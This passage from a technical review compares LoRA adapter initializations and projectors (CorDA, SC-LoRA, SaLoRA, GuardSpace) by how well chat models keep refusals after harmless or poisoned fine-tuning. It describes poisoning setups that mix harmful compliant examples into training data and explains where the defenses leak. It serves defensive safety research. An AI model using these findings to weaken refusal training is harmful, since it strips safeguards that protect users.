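The size of the initial A probably doesn't explain PivotLoRA's gains, but the comparison doesn't rule it out. On BERT-base, PivotLoRA's A starts about seven times smaller than a normal random A. The baseline's A in the main comparison started even larger than normal because of how the code stored it, but PivotLoRA also did better than a normal random start in 28 of 30 settings. However, PivotLoRA's main classification protocol gives B an average learning rate 16 times A's. Under Adam, the first weight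 change grows with both B's learning rate and the size of the initial A, so the higher rate could more than offset the smaller start. Subedi and colleagues ran separate controls for how the learning rate is divided between A and B. They also found that LoRAM did worse than standard LoRA in these settings even at its intended size, which wouldn't be expected if size alone explained the results.

The two conditions can also conflict. Fewer examples give a less reliable estimate of the directions in which activations vary. In BERT-base, the estimated subspace became unstable near the ratio of 10, where the gains were largest. A start computed from 16 examples may therefore depend a good deal on which 16 are used.

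A smaller experiment extended the method to generated answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the activations that predict the answer's words raised accuracy by 4.5 points on GSM8K and by 3.6 on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. Open-ended answers have no classes, so ρ can't be computed for them, and nothing yet predicts when a start will help.

### From accuracy to refusals

None of these studies measured refusals, and most could not have. Lee and colleagues used only base models, and He and colleagues used one for their main sweep, so there was little or no safety training to lose. Lee and colleagues note that a start that doesn't improve accuracy could still have other advantages, such as less forgetting.

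Equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal behavior, as the three-number example showed. The 100,000 math problems largely determine how the model does math, so the start hardly affects the score. But they include no harmful requests, so they barely constrain refusals. Refusals therefore resemble the few-shot case, or an extreme version of it, and the starting direction could affect them even where it doesn't affect accuracy. This is an inference from the few-shot results and needs a direct test.

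A fair test can't simply give every start the same learning rate. Suppose someone repeated the Llama-2-7B comparison at 0.00002 with a chat model and found that standard LoRA kept more refusals than PiSSA. Standard LoRA had learned much less math than PiSSA at that rate (22.7 percent against 29.8), so it might have kept more refusals only because it had changed less. At a high rate, the bias could be reversed.

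Giving each start its own best rate removes the difference in task performance, but the weights may still have moved by different amounts. The size of the update therefore needs to be measured as well. For a start whose product the frozen weights cancel, that size is

‖BA − B0A0‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared entries, combined over all adapted layers. For a start that leaves its product in the model, the full BA is the right quantity.

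A developer choosing a start wants to know which one keeps the most refusals at a given accuracy. If a start keeps more refusals because it reaches that accuracy with a smaller weight change, the developer still benefits. A researcher who wants to attribute the benefit to the start's directions has to show that it remains when the updates are also the same size. Matching both accuracy and update size exactly won't always be possible, but the researcher can measure refusals at every learning rate in the sweep, with several seeds, and plot them against both. If one start keeps more refusals than another at the same accuracy and update size, its directions become a plausible explanation.

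The size-matched experiment with LoRAM suggests a further control that replaces the computed directions with sine waves or random perpendicular directions, keeps the starting size, and tunes the learning rate again. If a safety benefit remains, it didn't depend on the computed directions.

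## Starts computed from task examples and refusal examples: CorDA and SC-LoRA

Designers can also compute an adapter's start from activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers pass to one another as it processes text. They can then choose an ability to protect by supplying examples of it. CorDA uses one set of examples, taken either from the new task or from the knowledge that should survive training. SC-LoRA uses both kinds, with refusals of harmful requests as the examples of what to protect. Its two experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat measured refusals directly.

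### CorDA's two modes

PiSSA and MiLoRA rank the components of a weight matrix W0 without using any data. *CorDA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranks them by how much they matter on a chosen set of examples. The method runs 256 examples through the model and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. It then computes C = XXᵀ, which measures how strongly the examples use each input direction, and applies the singular value decomposition to W0C instead of W0.

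Multiplying every piece of the result on the right by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, turns the sum back into W0. The pieces with the largest singular values are now the ones that contribute most on these examples. (If C has no inverse, CorDA adds positive numbers to its diagonal until it has one.)

For example, a layer with two inputs might have a weight matrix W0 with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the ordinary decomposition, the first input's component ranks first. If the second input is much larger in the examples, so that C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then W0C has 2 and 9 on its diagonal, and the second input's component ranks first.

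CorDA's task mode (instruction-previewed adaptation) takes its examples from the fine-tuning data and starts the adapter from the r largest pieces. Its knowledge mode (knowledge-preserved adaptation) uses examples of what the model should retain, such as general-knowledge questions, and starts the adapter from the r smallest pieces. In both modes, the rest of W0 stays frozen as the residual weight.

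A pruning test supports the ranking. Yang and colleagues removed the 1,024 weakest components from every weight matrix in LLaMA-2-7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Removing the components ranked weakest by the ordinary decomposition raised perplexity from 5.5 to 73.9. Removing those ranked weakest by CorDA, using 256 Wikipedia samples, raised it only to 6.4. Perplexity was 6.6 when CorDA used 32 Wikipedia samples and 8.7 when it used 256 samples of newspaper text. A few dozen examples are therefore enough to find components that matter little for similar text, though the choice transfers less well to other text.

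CorDA also changes the relative sizes of A and B at the start. It splits each singular value evenly between them, as PiSSA does, but puts C⁻¹ entirely into A. In the two-input example, the task mode starts with a 3 in B and a 1/3 in A, while PiSSA would start both at about 1.4. Multiplying C by 100 would make B ten times larger and A ten times smaller without changing their product. Since the balance between A and B affects what an adapter learns, a difference in results between CorDA and PiSSA could come from this balance rather than from the directions they start with.

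### How much knowledge survives

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 100,000 math examples at rank 128, then tested it on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NQ Open. They varied the examples that determined the weakest components. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Start | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K (math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.5 | 15.0 | not reported |
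| Standard LoRA | 44.2 | 1.9 | 42.7 |
| PiSSA | 39.7 | 1.0 | 51.5 |
| Weakest components, no examples | 39.9 | 4.2 | 43.3 |
| Weakest components, Wikipedia text | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.0 |
| Weakest components, TriviaQA questions | 44.6 | 8.9 | 44.8 |
| Weakest components, NQ Open questions | 44.3 | 9.4 | 44.6 |

The examples matter on NQ Open. MiLoRA's formula, which starts from the weakest components without using any examples, preserved less than half as much NQ Open performance as starting from the components the model uses least on general-knowledge questions. The TriviaQA questions worked almost as well as NQ Open's own, so the benefit doesn't come just from memorizing the test set. The knowledge mode also scored slightly higher on math than standard LoRA, so learning less doesn't explain why it forgot less. On TriviaQA, however, it had no advantage over standard LoRA.

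CorDA's task mode scored 53.9 percent on GSM8K, above PiSSA's 51.5. All of these runs used a learning rate of 0.00002. Lee and colleagues later found that PiSSA had a large lead over standard LoRA at that rate, but that the lead disappeared after tuning. CorDA's lead in math may also disappear after tuning.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the math comparison in *LoRA-Null*, and their results support the knowledge mode on the older LLaMA-2-7B but not consistently on the newer LLaMA-3-8B. On LLaMA-2-7B, CorDA scored 7.2 percent on NQ Open and standard LoRA scored 1.2. On LLaMA-3-8B, CorDA scored 7.9 and standard LoRA 8.3, and CorDA was also slightly worse on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues had reported the opposite order for LLaMA-3-8B, with CorDA at 9.6 and LoRA at 8.8. Both gaps are small, so CorDA probably has little or no advantage on that model after math training.

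Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation*, point out that CorDA draws its 256 examples at random and that an unrepresentative draw can weaken the start. Their revised method, CorDA++, makes several draws and picks, for each layer, the one that best concentrates the ability in a few components. It also gives different layers different ranks. It raised the TriviaQA score after math training from 44.3 ± 0.2 to 46.4 ± 0.3 percent. A safety-oriented start would have the same problem if its sample of harmful requests left out, say, fraud.

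### One formula for learning and keeping

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CorDA makes the designer choose between learning the task faster and protecting old abilities. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025) try to do both in *SC-LoRA*. They look for directions that matter to the new task but not to the ability they want to keep. They find these directions in each layer's outputs, h = W0x, whereas CorDA uses the layer's inputs.

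Let Q be a matrix whose r columns are perpendicular and have length one. These columns span a subspace of the possible outputs. The part of h inside that subspace is QQᵀh, and its squared length is |Qᵀh|². Luo and colleagues want this to be large on task examples and small on refusal examples, so they maximize

R = (1 − β) × (average of |Qᵀh|² on task examples) − β × (average of |Qᵀh|² on refusal examples).

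The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much protecting refusals counts against learning the task. Now write Cov+ for the average of hhᵀ over the task examples and Cov− for the average over the refusal examples. For a single column q, the average of (q · h)² is qᵀCov q. Adding up the columns gives

R = q1ᵀDq1 + q2ᵀDq2 + … + qrᵀDqr, where D = (1 − β)Cov+ − βCov−.

An eigenvector of D is a direction that D stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor. For a symmetric matrix such as D, this sum is largest when the columns of Q are the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. SC-LoRA then sets

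B0 = Q and A0 = QᵀW0.

The product B0A0x equals QQᵀh, so at the start of training the adapter produces the part of the layer's output that lies in the chosen subspace, and the residual weight produces the rest.

Suppose a layer has two output directions. Task examples use them with strengths 10 and 6, and refusal examples with strengths 8 and 1. At β = 0.2, the eigenvalues of D are 6.4 and 4.6, so a rank-1 adapter gets the first direction, which the task uses most. At β = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2.5, so the adapter gets the second direction, which refusals hardly use.

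The effect of a given β can depend on the length of the examples. SC-LoRA sums a layer's outputs over all the tokens in an example before computing the averages, so longer examples tend to count for more. If the task examples are much longer than the refusals, even β = 0.5 may favor the task heavily.

When β is 1, many directions tie for first place, so maximum protection isn't well defined. Luo and colleagues use 256 refusal examples, which can span at most 256 directions. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, that leaves at least 3,840 tied directions with a strength of exactly zero. Setting β slightly below 1 lets the task examples break the tie. But a direction that the 256 sampled refusals never used could still matter for other refusals.

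### Refusals after harmless training

In their first safety experiment, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over SAMSum, a set of 14,732 conversations with summaries. They computed Cov+ from 256 of these conversations and Cov− from 256 harmful questions paired with refusals. CorDA's two modes used the same two samples. They trained all adapters at rank 128 with a learning rate of 0.00002.

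They then asked each model the 330 harmful questions from Qi and colleagues, none of which were used to compute the start. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rated the answers on the same five-point scale, and the harmful-answer rate is again the share rated 5. The summary score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Start | Harmful answers out of 330 | Harmful-answer rate | Summary score |
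|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 1.2% | 24.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18 | 5.5% | 51.4 |
| Standard LoRA | 8 | 2.4% | 50.3 |
| PiSSA | 14 | 4.2% | 51.9 |
| CorDA, task mode | 11 | 3.3% | 44.6 |
| CorDA, knowledge mode | 2 | 0.6% | 50.9 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 6 | 1.8% | 52.5 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.7 | 6 | 1.8% | 52.1 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 0 | 0.0% | 51.7 |

Most of these differences amount to a few answers. PiSSA gave 14 harmful answers and standard LoRA gave 8, but if both had the same underlying rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 29 percent of the time. Standard LoRA's rise from four harmful answers to eight could easily be chance too, so this experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning with standard LoRA damaged refusals.

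The gap between PiSSA and SC-LoRA at β = 0.9 is harder to dismiss. They had almost equal summary scores and the same learning rate, but PiSSA gave 14 harmful answers and SC-LoRA gave none. Chance variation in the answers would produce a split that uneven about once in 8,000 times, assuming the answers are independent and ignoring differences between training runs. Zero harmful answers out of 330 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 percent, so it isn't evidence that SC-LoRA made the model safer than it was before training.

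### Math data with harmful examples mixed in

The second experiment used poisoned data and produced much larger differences. Luo and colleagues took 25,600 math problems with solutions and replaced 256 of them (1 percent) with harmful questions and compliant answers, or one or two in each batch of 128. They trained for one pass (200 steps) and also tried standard LoRA at higher learning rates.

| Start | Learning rate | Harmful answers out of 330 | Harmful-answer rate |
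|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 0.00002 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Standard LoRA | 0.0001 | 137 | 41.5% |
| PiSSA | 0.00002 | 97 | 29.4% |
| CorDA, task mode | 0.00002 | 222 | 67.3% |
| CorDA, knowledge mode | 0.00002 | 4 | 1.2% |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 0.00002 | 4 | 1.2% |

SC-LoRA also had the highest accuracy on GSM8K, 3.8 points above full fine-tuning. Its combination of high accuracy and a low harmful-answer rate is the best evidence for the method. The low rate alone would be weak evidence, because standard LoRA had the same rate at its lowest learning rate, where it had learned less math. The knowledge mode of CorDA also scored lower than SC-LoRA in math, so it may have stayed safe partly by learning less of everything, including the harmful examples.

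CorDA's task mode did the reverse, with a rate of 67.3 percent, the worst in the experiment. Poisoned examples probably don't explain this, because Luo and colleagues computed the start from the original math dataset. This start may make the adapter learn everything faster, including the 1 percent of the data that teaches it to comply. CorDA's formula can produce a large B, which would speed up learning whichever directions the formula selected.

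### PiSSA and LoRA at equal accuracy

PiSSA gave fewer harmful answers than standard LoRA when the two models had learned about the same amount of math. When Luo and colleagues trained both at a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA gave 97 harmful answers and LoRA gave 4, but LoRA had also learned less math. Raising LoRA's learning rate to 0.0001 brought its accuracy to 41.9 percent, close to PiSSA's 41.8, and increased its harmful answers to 137.

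So the ranking reverses when the two starts do equally well on the task. The 12-point gap has a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 19 points, counting only the uncertainty from having 330 questions. With one training run for each start, we can't conclude that PiSSA is safer than LoRA, but we can reject the simpler claim that training the strongest components destroys refusals while a random start preserves them. On this data, most of LoRA's apparent safety came from a learning rate too low for it to learn much.

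Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue for this kind of comparison in general. They observe that safety researchers often choose ranks, learning rates and training lengths arbitrarily, whereas practitioners choose whatever performs best on the task. Safety results from settings nobody would use are therefore weak evidence about the models people deploy.

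SC-LoRA should still be safer than the other starts when compared at equal accuracy, since it already had the highest accuracy. The other starts would need more training or a higher learning rate to match it, and a higher rate made refusals much worse for standard LoRA. However, it is unknown how far the weights moved from each start. SC-LoRA could be safer because its updates were smaller rather than because their directions were better, although it would then have to learn more math from a smaller change.

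### One seed, a tuned β and one judge

Every result from Luo and colleagues comes from a single seed. This matters most for the poisoned data, because corrupted examples can make results vary widely between seeds, as they did in the study of wrongly labeled Yelp reviews. That study corrupted 40 percent of the labels, so poisoning 1 percent of the data may cause less variation, but a single run can't show whether it does. The results are somewhat more credible because SC-LoRA behaved similarly in both experiments and its average harmfulness score on the summarization task fell from 1.16 to 1.15 to 1.10 as β rose.

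Luo and colleagues also tuned β to find a good balance, but ran PiSSA and CorDA at one setting each. If they chose β by looking at the same 330 questions, the zero at β = 0.9 partly reflects that choice. This can't explain the gap between 4 harmful answers and 97, but it could explain the two-answer gap between SC-LoRA and CorDA's knowledge mode after harmless training.

Scores for the same model also differ between studies by a similar amount. Qi and colleagues put the same questions to Llama-2-7B-Chat before fine-tuning, with GPT-4 as the judge, and reported a rate of 0.3 percent, which corresponds to one harmful answer. Luo and colleagues counted four. This difference of three answers could come from the judge or from how the answers were generated, and it is larger than the difference of two between SC-LoRA and CorDA.

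Vishnubhotla and colleagues found larger problems of this kind. They fine-tuned four small chat models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks, using two automated judges. Their conclusions about fine-tuning depended on the benchmark and the judge. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and one judge, Llama Guard, rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A math-trained model could also give strange answers to harmful questions, so someone should read a sample of the 222 answers before attributing them all to CorDA's task mode.

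They also found that harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes over the data and then fell. Luo and colleagues stopped after one pass in both experiments, when the less protected starts may have been near their most harmful. Longer training might narrow the gaps between starts on harmless data. Its effect on poisoned data is harder to predict because it would also repeat the harmful examples.

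A useful control would compute Cov− from neutral text instead of refusals and tune β again. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced general-knowledge questions with Wikipedia text, which preserved some of the knowledge but less than the questions did. If neutral text preserved SC-LoRA's refusals equally well, their protection would not depend on the refusal examples.

### Training can leave the chosen subspace

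SC-LoRA stands for subspace-constrained LoRA, but nothing holds the adapter in its subspace once training begins. The first-step formula shows how it can leave. Suppose the model trains on a math problem x with output h, and let g be the gradient at the layer's output. Let x′ be the layer's input for a harmful request and h′ the output. Putting SC-LoRA's starting matrices into the two-term formula, −η(G AᵀA + BBᵀG), gives the change in the layer's output on the harmful request:

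−η [g (Qᵀh · Qᵀh′) + QQᵀg (x · x′)].

The first term is small if the output on the harmful request has only a small component in the subspace, which is the purpose of a high β. But g can point in any direction, so this term can change the output in directions outside the subspace. The second term stays inside the subspace, but its size depends on how similar the two inputs are, and the start doesn't reduce that similarity. SC-LoRA thus weakens the first term and limits the directions of the second, but math training can still disturb a refusal through either.

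Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that the start doesn't strongly constrain later updates. In a third experiment, they trained on math while trying to preserve general knowledge, using knowledge questions in place of refusals. Scores on NQ Open still dropped.

Tang and colleagues tested how much it helps to constrain the adapter during training as well as choose its start. Their method, LoRA-Null, finds the input directions that general-knowledge questions use least and starts the adapter from the part of W0 that acts on those directions. One version trains both matrices. The other freezes A, so the adapter responds only to those directions throughout training. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B after math training at rank 128, and includes LoRA-FA, which freezes a random A.

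| Start | A during training | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | trained | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| LoRA-FA | frozen | 45.0 | 3.1 | 35.6 |
| LoRA-Null | trained | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LoRA-Null | frozen | 51.0 | 9.8 | 39.7 |

Most of the benefit came from the initialization. Choosing quiet directions raised the NQ Open score by 6.8 points, and freezing A added 1.8 more but lowered the math score by almost five points. On LLaMA-3-8B, freezing A had no consistent effect on the knowledge scores. This fits the earlier evidence that A rotates little in ordinary fine-tuning.

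Freezing A didn't fully protect the knowledge either. The original model scored 18.8 percent on NQ Open, about twice the score of the model trained with A frozen. The questions still activate the chosen directions a little, and 256 samples can't represent everything the model knows. Part of the drop might also come from a change in answer format, since the test requires an exact match and TriviaQA fell by only 1.5 points.

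Refusals may be harder to protect with a start alone. Training on math data doesn't particularly push A toward the directions that general knowledge uses, so A can stay where it began. Poisoned data rewards the model for complying with harmful requests, which directly opposes the refusals that the start is meant to preserve. SC-LoRA withstood 200 steps of this training at a low learning rate, but was not tested with longer training or higher learning rates. GuardSpace (Zhang et al.) applies the formula from CorDA's knowledge mode to harmful prompts, but adds a fixed projector because the adapter's updates can still change safe answers.

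## Safe starts with and without a fixed constraint: SaLoRA and GuardSpace

SC-LoRA's initialization preserved Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals through 200 steps of training on lightly poisoned data, but the method did not constrain the adapter once training began. SaLoRA and GuardSpace also compute an initialization, and each adds a fixed matrix that constrains the adapter throughout training. Comparing versions with and without the fixed matrix shows how much of the safety comes from the initialization.

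### What harmless training changes inside the model

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, first examined what LoRA changes in a model that stops refusing harmful prompts. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts followed by refusals from harmless exchanges. The same probes lost more than 10 percent of their accuracy at every layer when applied to versions of the model fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers concluded that LoRA had altered the features that trigger refusals.

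Their explanation is that harmless prompts also activate the weights that refusals depend on, so the gradient from harmless data overlaps with those weights. They prove a lower bound on this overlap, but the bound is proportional to the smallest singular value of the gradient at the layer's outputs, which can be zero.

A drop in probe accuracy could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or only that its activations have shifted. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight chat models and 138 versions of them fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, probes from the original models worked about as well on every fine-tuned version as on the originals, even on one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests.

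The change appeared at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the answer, where the model computes the first token of its reply. At that token, the probes kept a median of 38 percent of their original separation in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 points, compared with 87 percent in the other models.

The fine-tuned models therefore still encode that a request is harmful, but refuse it less often. This limits what can be concluded from SaLoRA's probes, which averaged activations over all tokens and so couldn't show at which tokens the change occurred. Their accuracy could also have fallen just because scores had moved past a fixed threshold. Some of the shift is unrelated to safety, since a probe that Cao and colleagues trained to detect long requests also separated them from short ones less well at the template's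 last token. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the shift causes the weaker refusals.

### SaLoRA's safety module and its start

SaLoRA removes certain directions from the adapter's output. It runs about 300 harmful prompts with refusals through the model and finds the 32 strongest directions in each layer's outputs. With these directions as the columns of S, the safety module is

M = I − SSᵀ.

The layer computes (W0 − MB0A0)x + MBAx. For any A and B, multiplying by M removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along the 32 protected directions. If a layer had three outputs and the first were protected, M would turn an adapter output of (5, 2, −1) into (0, 2, −1).

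The start has a different purpose. The module makes training harder, so Li, Si and colleagues choose starting values that suit the new task. They first find the r strongest output directions on task examples, which form the columns of T. Setting B0 = T and A0 = TᵀW0 would nearly reproduce SC-LoRA's start at β = 0, where refusals have no weight. Because those two matrices differ in size, they instead take PiSSA's starting values and filter B through the task directions:

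B0 = TTᵀUr√Σr and A0 = √ΣrVrᵀ.

Nothing in this formula refers to refusals. When Li, Si and colleagues replaced it with the standard start but kept the module, Llama-2-7B-Chat did worse on commonsense questions than with plain LoRA. They reported only accuracy for this version, so the ablation shows that the formula's start helps the model learn, but not how it affects refusals.

### Harmful answers after harmless training

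Li, Si and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models for one pass over Alpaca at a learning rate of 0.0002. They tested the models on harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, excluding those they had used to build the module. The table gives the harmful-answer rate, which is the percentage of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe. DoRA is a LoRA variant that also trains the lengths of the weight vectors.

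| Model and rank | Before fine-tuning | Standard LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, rank 16 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 31.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, rank 32 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 25.3 | 35.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, rank 16 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, rank 32 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rank 16 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rank 32 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
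| Mistral-7B, rank 16 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 64.5 | 83.3 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B, rank 32 | 47.8 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 86.9 | 36.5 |

SaLoRA cut the harmful-answer rate by about half or more compared with standard LoRA in every case. A second experiment makes it unlikely that the model was safer only because it had learned less. After training on 15,000 commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat was safer and more accurate with SaLoRA than with standard LoRA at every rank. The table shows the harmful-answer rate, with average accuracy in parentheses.

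| Method | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 7.8 (59.2) | 5.8 (60.5) | 8.5 (62.8) |
| DoRA | 2.9 (61.3) | 7.8 (61.9) | 9.4 (63.5) |
| PiSSA | 5.8 (61.2) | 9.4 (61.9) | 10.1 (65.9) |
| SaLoRA | 0.0 (62.9) | 1.4 (62.3) | 0.7 (65.7) |

PiSSA and standard LoRA differ only in their starts, and PiSSA gave more harmful answers in all eight comparisons on Alpaca. If the two starts were equally safe, all eight comparisons would favor the same one less than 1 percent of the time. But the learning rate is a likely explanation. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA's best learning rate for math on Llama-2-7B was 0.0002, while standard LoRA did best at three times that. PiSSA was also more accurate than standard LoRA at every rank in the commonsense experiment, so it may have learned more from the same data.

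Li, Si and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between seeds. Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance rates typically spanned 5 points across three runs differing only in the seed, and in one case 26. Many of the gaps between LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA are smaller than 5 points, but SaLoRA's advantage of 20 to 27 points on Llama-2-7B is much harder to attribute to chance.

### SaLoRA with harmful examples in the data

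Two other groups tested SaLoRA on data in which 5 percent of the examples were harmful, and it gave much less protection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 examples. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 and trained for three passes. Both counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful.

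| Study | Model | Standard LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 84% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 94% | 88% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 48.9% | 54.6% |

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues built the module from only 64 safety examples, which may have weakened it. They were also promoting their own method, which corrects the adapter after training and brought both models below 2 percent. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested harmless data and report near-perfect refusals with SaLoRA. But standard LoRA did no clear damage in that test (it raised Llama's refusal rate from 82 to 95 percent), so SaLoRA had little damage to prevent.

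A likely reason the module fails against harmful data is that it protects only 32 output directions in layers that have thousands. The adapter can still change a layer's response to a harmful prompt along all the other directions. The next layer then receives a different input, so its output can change even along its protected directions. Training on harmful examples pushes the adapter to make such changes.

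### GuardSpace's start and projector

GuardSpace limits which parts of its input the adapter can use. Zhang and colleagues initialize the adapter by applying CorDA's knowledge mode to 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. This mode ranks the components of W0C, where C measures how strongly the prompts use each input direction. The adapter starts from the 128 smallest components, which contribute least on harmful prompts.

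To check this ranking, they deleted up to 1,024 of the lowest-ranked components without any fine-tuning. The model still gave harmful answers to at most 5.2 percent of AdvBench prompts, whereas deleting many of the weakest components from an ordinary decomposition destroyed its refusals. The lowest-ranked components are therefore unimportant for refusals in the original model, but training changes them and can make them matter.

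The projector comes from a second set of 520 prompts. Zhang and colleagues compute C again and collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, which are the input directions that these prompts never use. With those eigenvectors as the columns of Q, the projector is P = QQᵀ, and the layer computes

(W0 − B0A0P)x + BAPx.

P removes everything from the adapter's input except the directions that the harmful prompts leave unused.

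### Removing the start or the projector

Zhang and colleagues tested the start and the projector separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training set had 900 GSM8K math problems and 100 harmful examples. The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers to new malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. It was 2.4 percent before fine-tuning.

| Start | Projector | Harmful-answer rate | GSM8K accuracy |
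|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Least safety-relevant components | no | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Standard | yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Least safety-relevant components | yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector lowered the rate by about 50 points with either start. The safe start lowered it by 4 points without the projector and by 1.6 points with it. Less learning can't explain the projector's effect, because the projector slightly raised math accuracy with the standard start.

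The start's small effects on safety could easily be noise. All the rates in the table are multiples of 0.4 percent, which would fit a test of 250 prompts, so 5.2 and 3.6 percent would be 13 and 9 answers. Runs also seem to vary a great deal, judging by what happened when Zhang and colleagues changed the share of harmful training data:

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
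| Standard LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Standard LoRA's rate fell by 22 points when the harmful share of the data rose from 10 to 15 percent. More harmful data is unlikely to have made the model safer, so the drop is probably due to chance, and a 4-point difference between two runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

The ablation may also understate how much the safe start protects the model. Its standard LoRA result is identical to that of the rank-8 baseline in the main comparison, while the safe start used 128 components. The larger adapter could have learned the harmful examples more thoroughly, hiding some of the safe start's protection. A standard start at rank 128 would have been a better baseline. Even so, the model with the safe start gave harmful answers 52 percent of the time, so the start was not enough to keep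 it safe under these conditions.

GuardSpace also led to fewer harmful answers than standard LoRA on two other models trained on the same mix. The rate was 3.2 percent with GuardSpace versus 30.0 percent with LoRA on Qwen-2-7B, and 2.8 percent versus 50.0 percent on Gemma-2-9B.

### Why the start drifts and the projector doesn't

Suppose the start is perfect, so that A0x′ = 0 for a harmful prompt with input x′. The model then trains on an example with input x, and g is the gradient at the layer's output. In the two-term step formula, the first term is then zero on the harmful prompt. The second, which comes from the change in A, shifts the layer's output by

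−η B0B0ᵀg (x · x′).

The change is zero only if the training input is perpendicular to the harmful input x′ or B0ᵀg is zero. A math problem may overlap with x′ only a little, but a poisoned example is itself a harmful request, so its overlap is large, and g pushes the output toward compliance. Poisoned data thus move A back into the directions that the initialization avoided.

With the projector, the adapter's output on the harmful prompt is BAPx′. Since Px′ = 0, this is zero for every A and B, regardless of the learning rate or length of training.

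A layer with two inputs and one output shows the difference a fixed constraint makes. Harmful prompts have the input (1, 0), and the adapter starts with A0 = (0, 1) and B0 = 1, so its output on them is 0. One training example is a harmful prompt with g = −1, so a higher output lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes A to (0.1, 1) and raises the adapter's output on harmful prompts to 0.1. Repeating the example raises it further. If a fixed projector removes the first input, the adapter receives (0, 0), so the gradients for A and B are zero and neither changes.

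The protection also carries from layer to layer. If the first adapted layer's output on a prompt is unchanged, the next layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the model. SaLoRA's module lacks this property because it lets the output change in unprotected directions.

*Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) points out that freezing A can also turn an initialization into a fixed constraint, though in LoRA-Null this lowered math performance by almost five points. A frozen A confines the adapter to r input directions. GuardSpace's projector lets A use every direction that the harmful prompts do not use, which may be why GuardSpace shows no such loss.

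### Limits of the projector

The guarantee covers only inputs in the directions that the sampled prompts span. When Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 prompts, the harmful-answer rate was 24.8 percent. With more than 220 prompts, it fell to between 4 and 6 percent.

Even for the sampled prompts, the guarantee may be only approximate. The 520 prompts probably contain more tokens than the 4,096 input dimensions of Llama-2-7B's attention layers. If so, few or no eigenvalues would be exactly zero, and the method would have to treat very small ones as zero.

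The sample also contains prompts without answers. If it includes the chat template, the projector keeps the first token of the reply unchanged, which the model computes at the template's last token. Cao and colleagues found the change linked to weaker refusals at that position, so protecting it may prevent most of the damage. But training on the later tokens of a harmful answer can still change the adapter. Such gaps may explain why the harmful-answer rate spiked when Zhang and colleagues started the adapter from 1,024 components, even with the projector in place.

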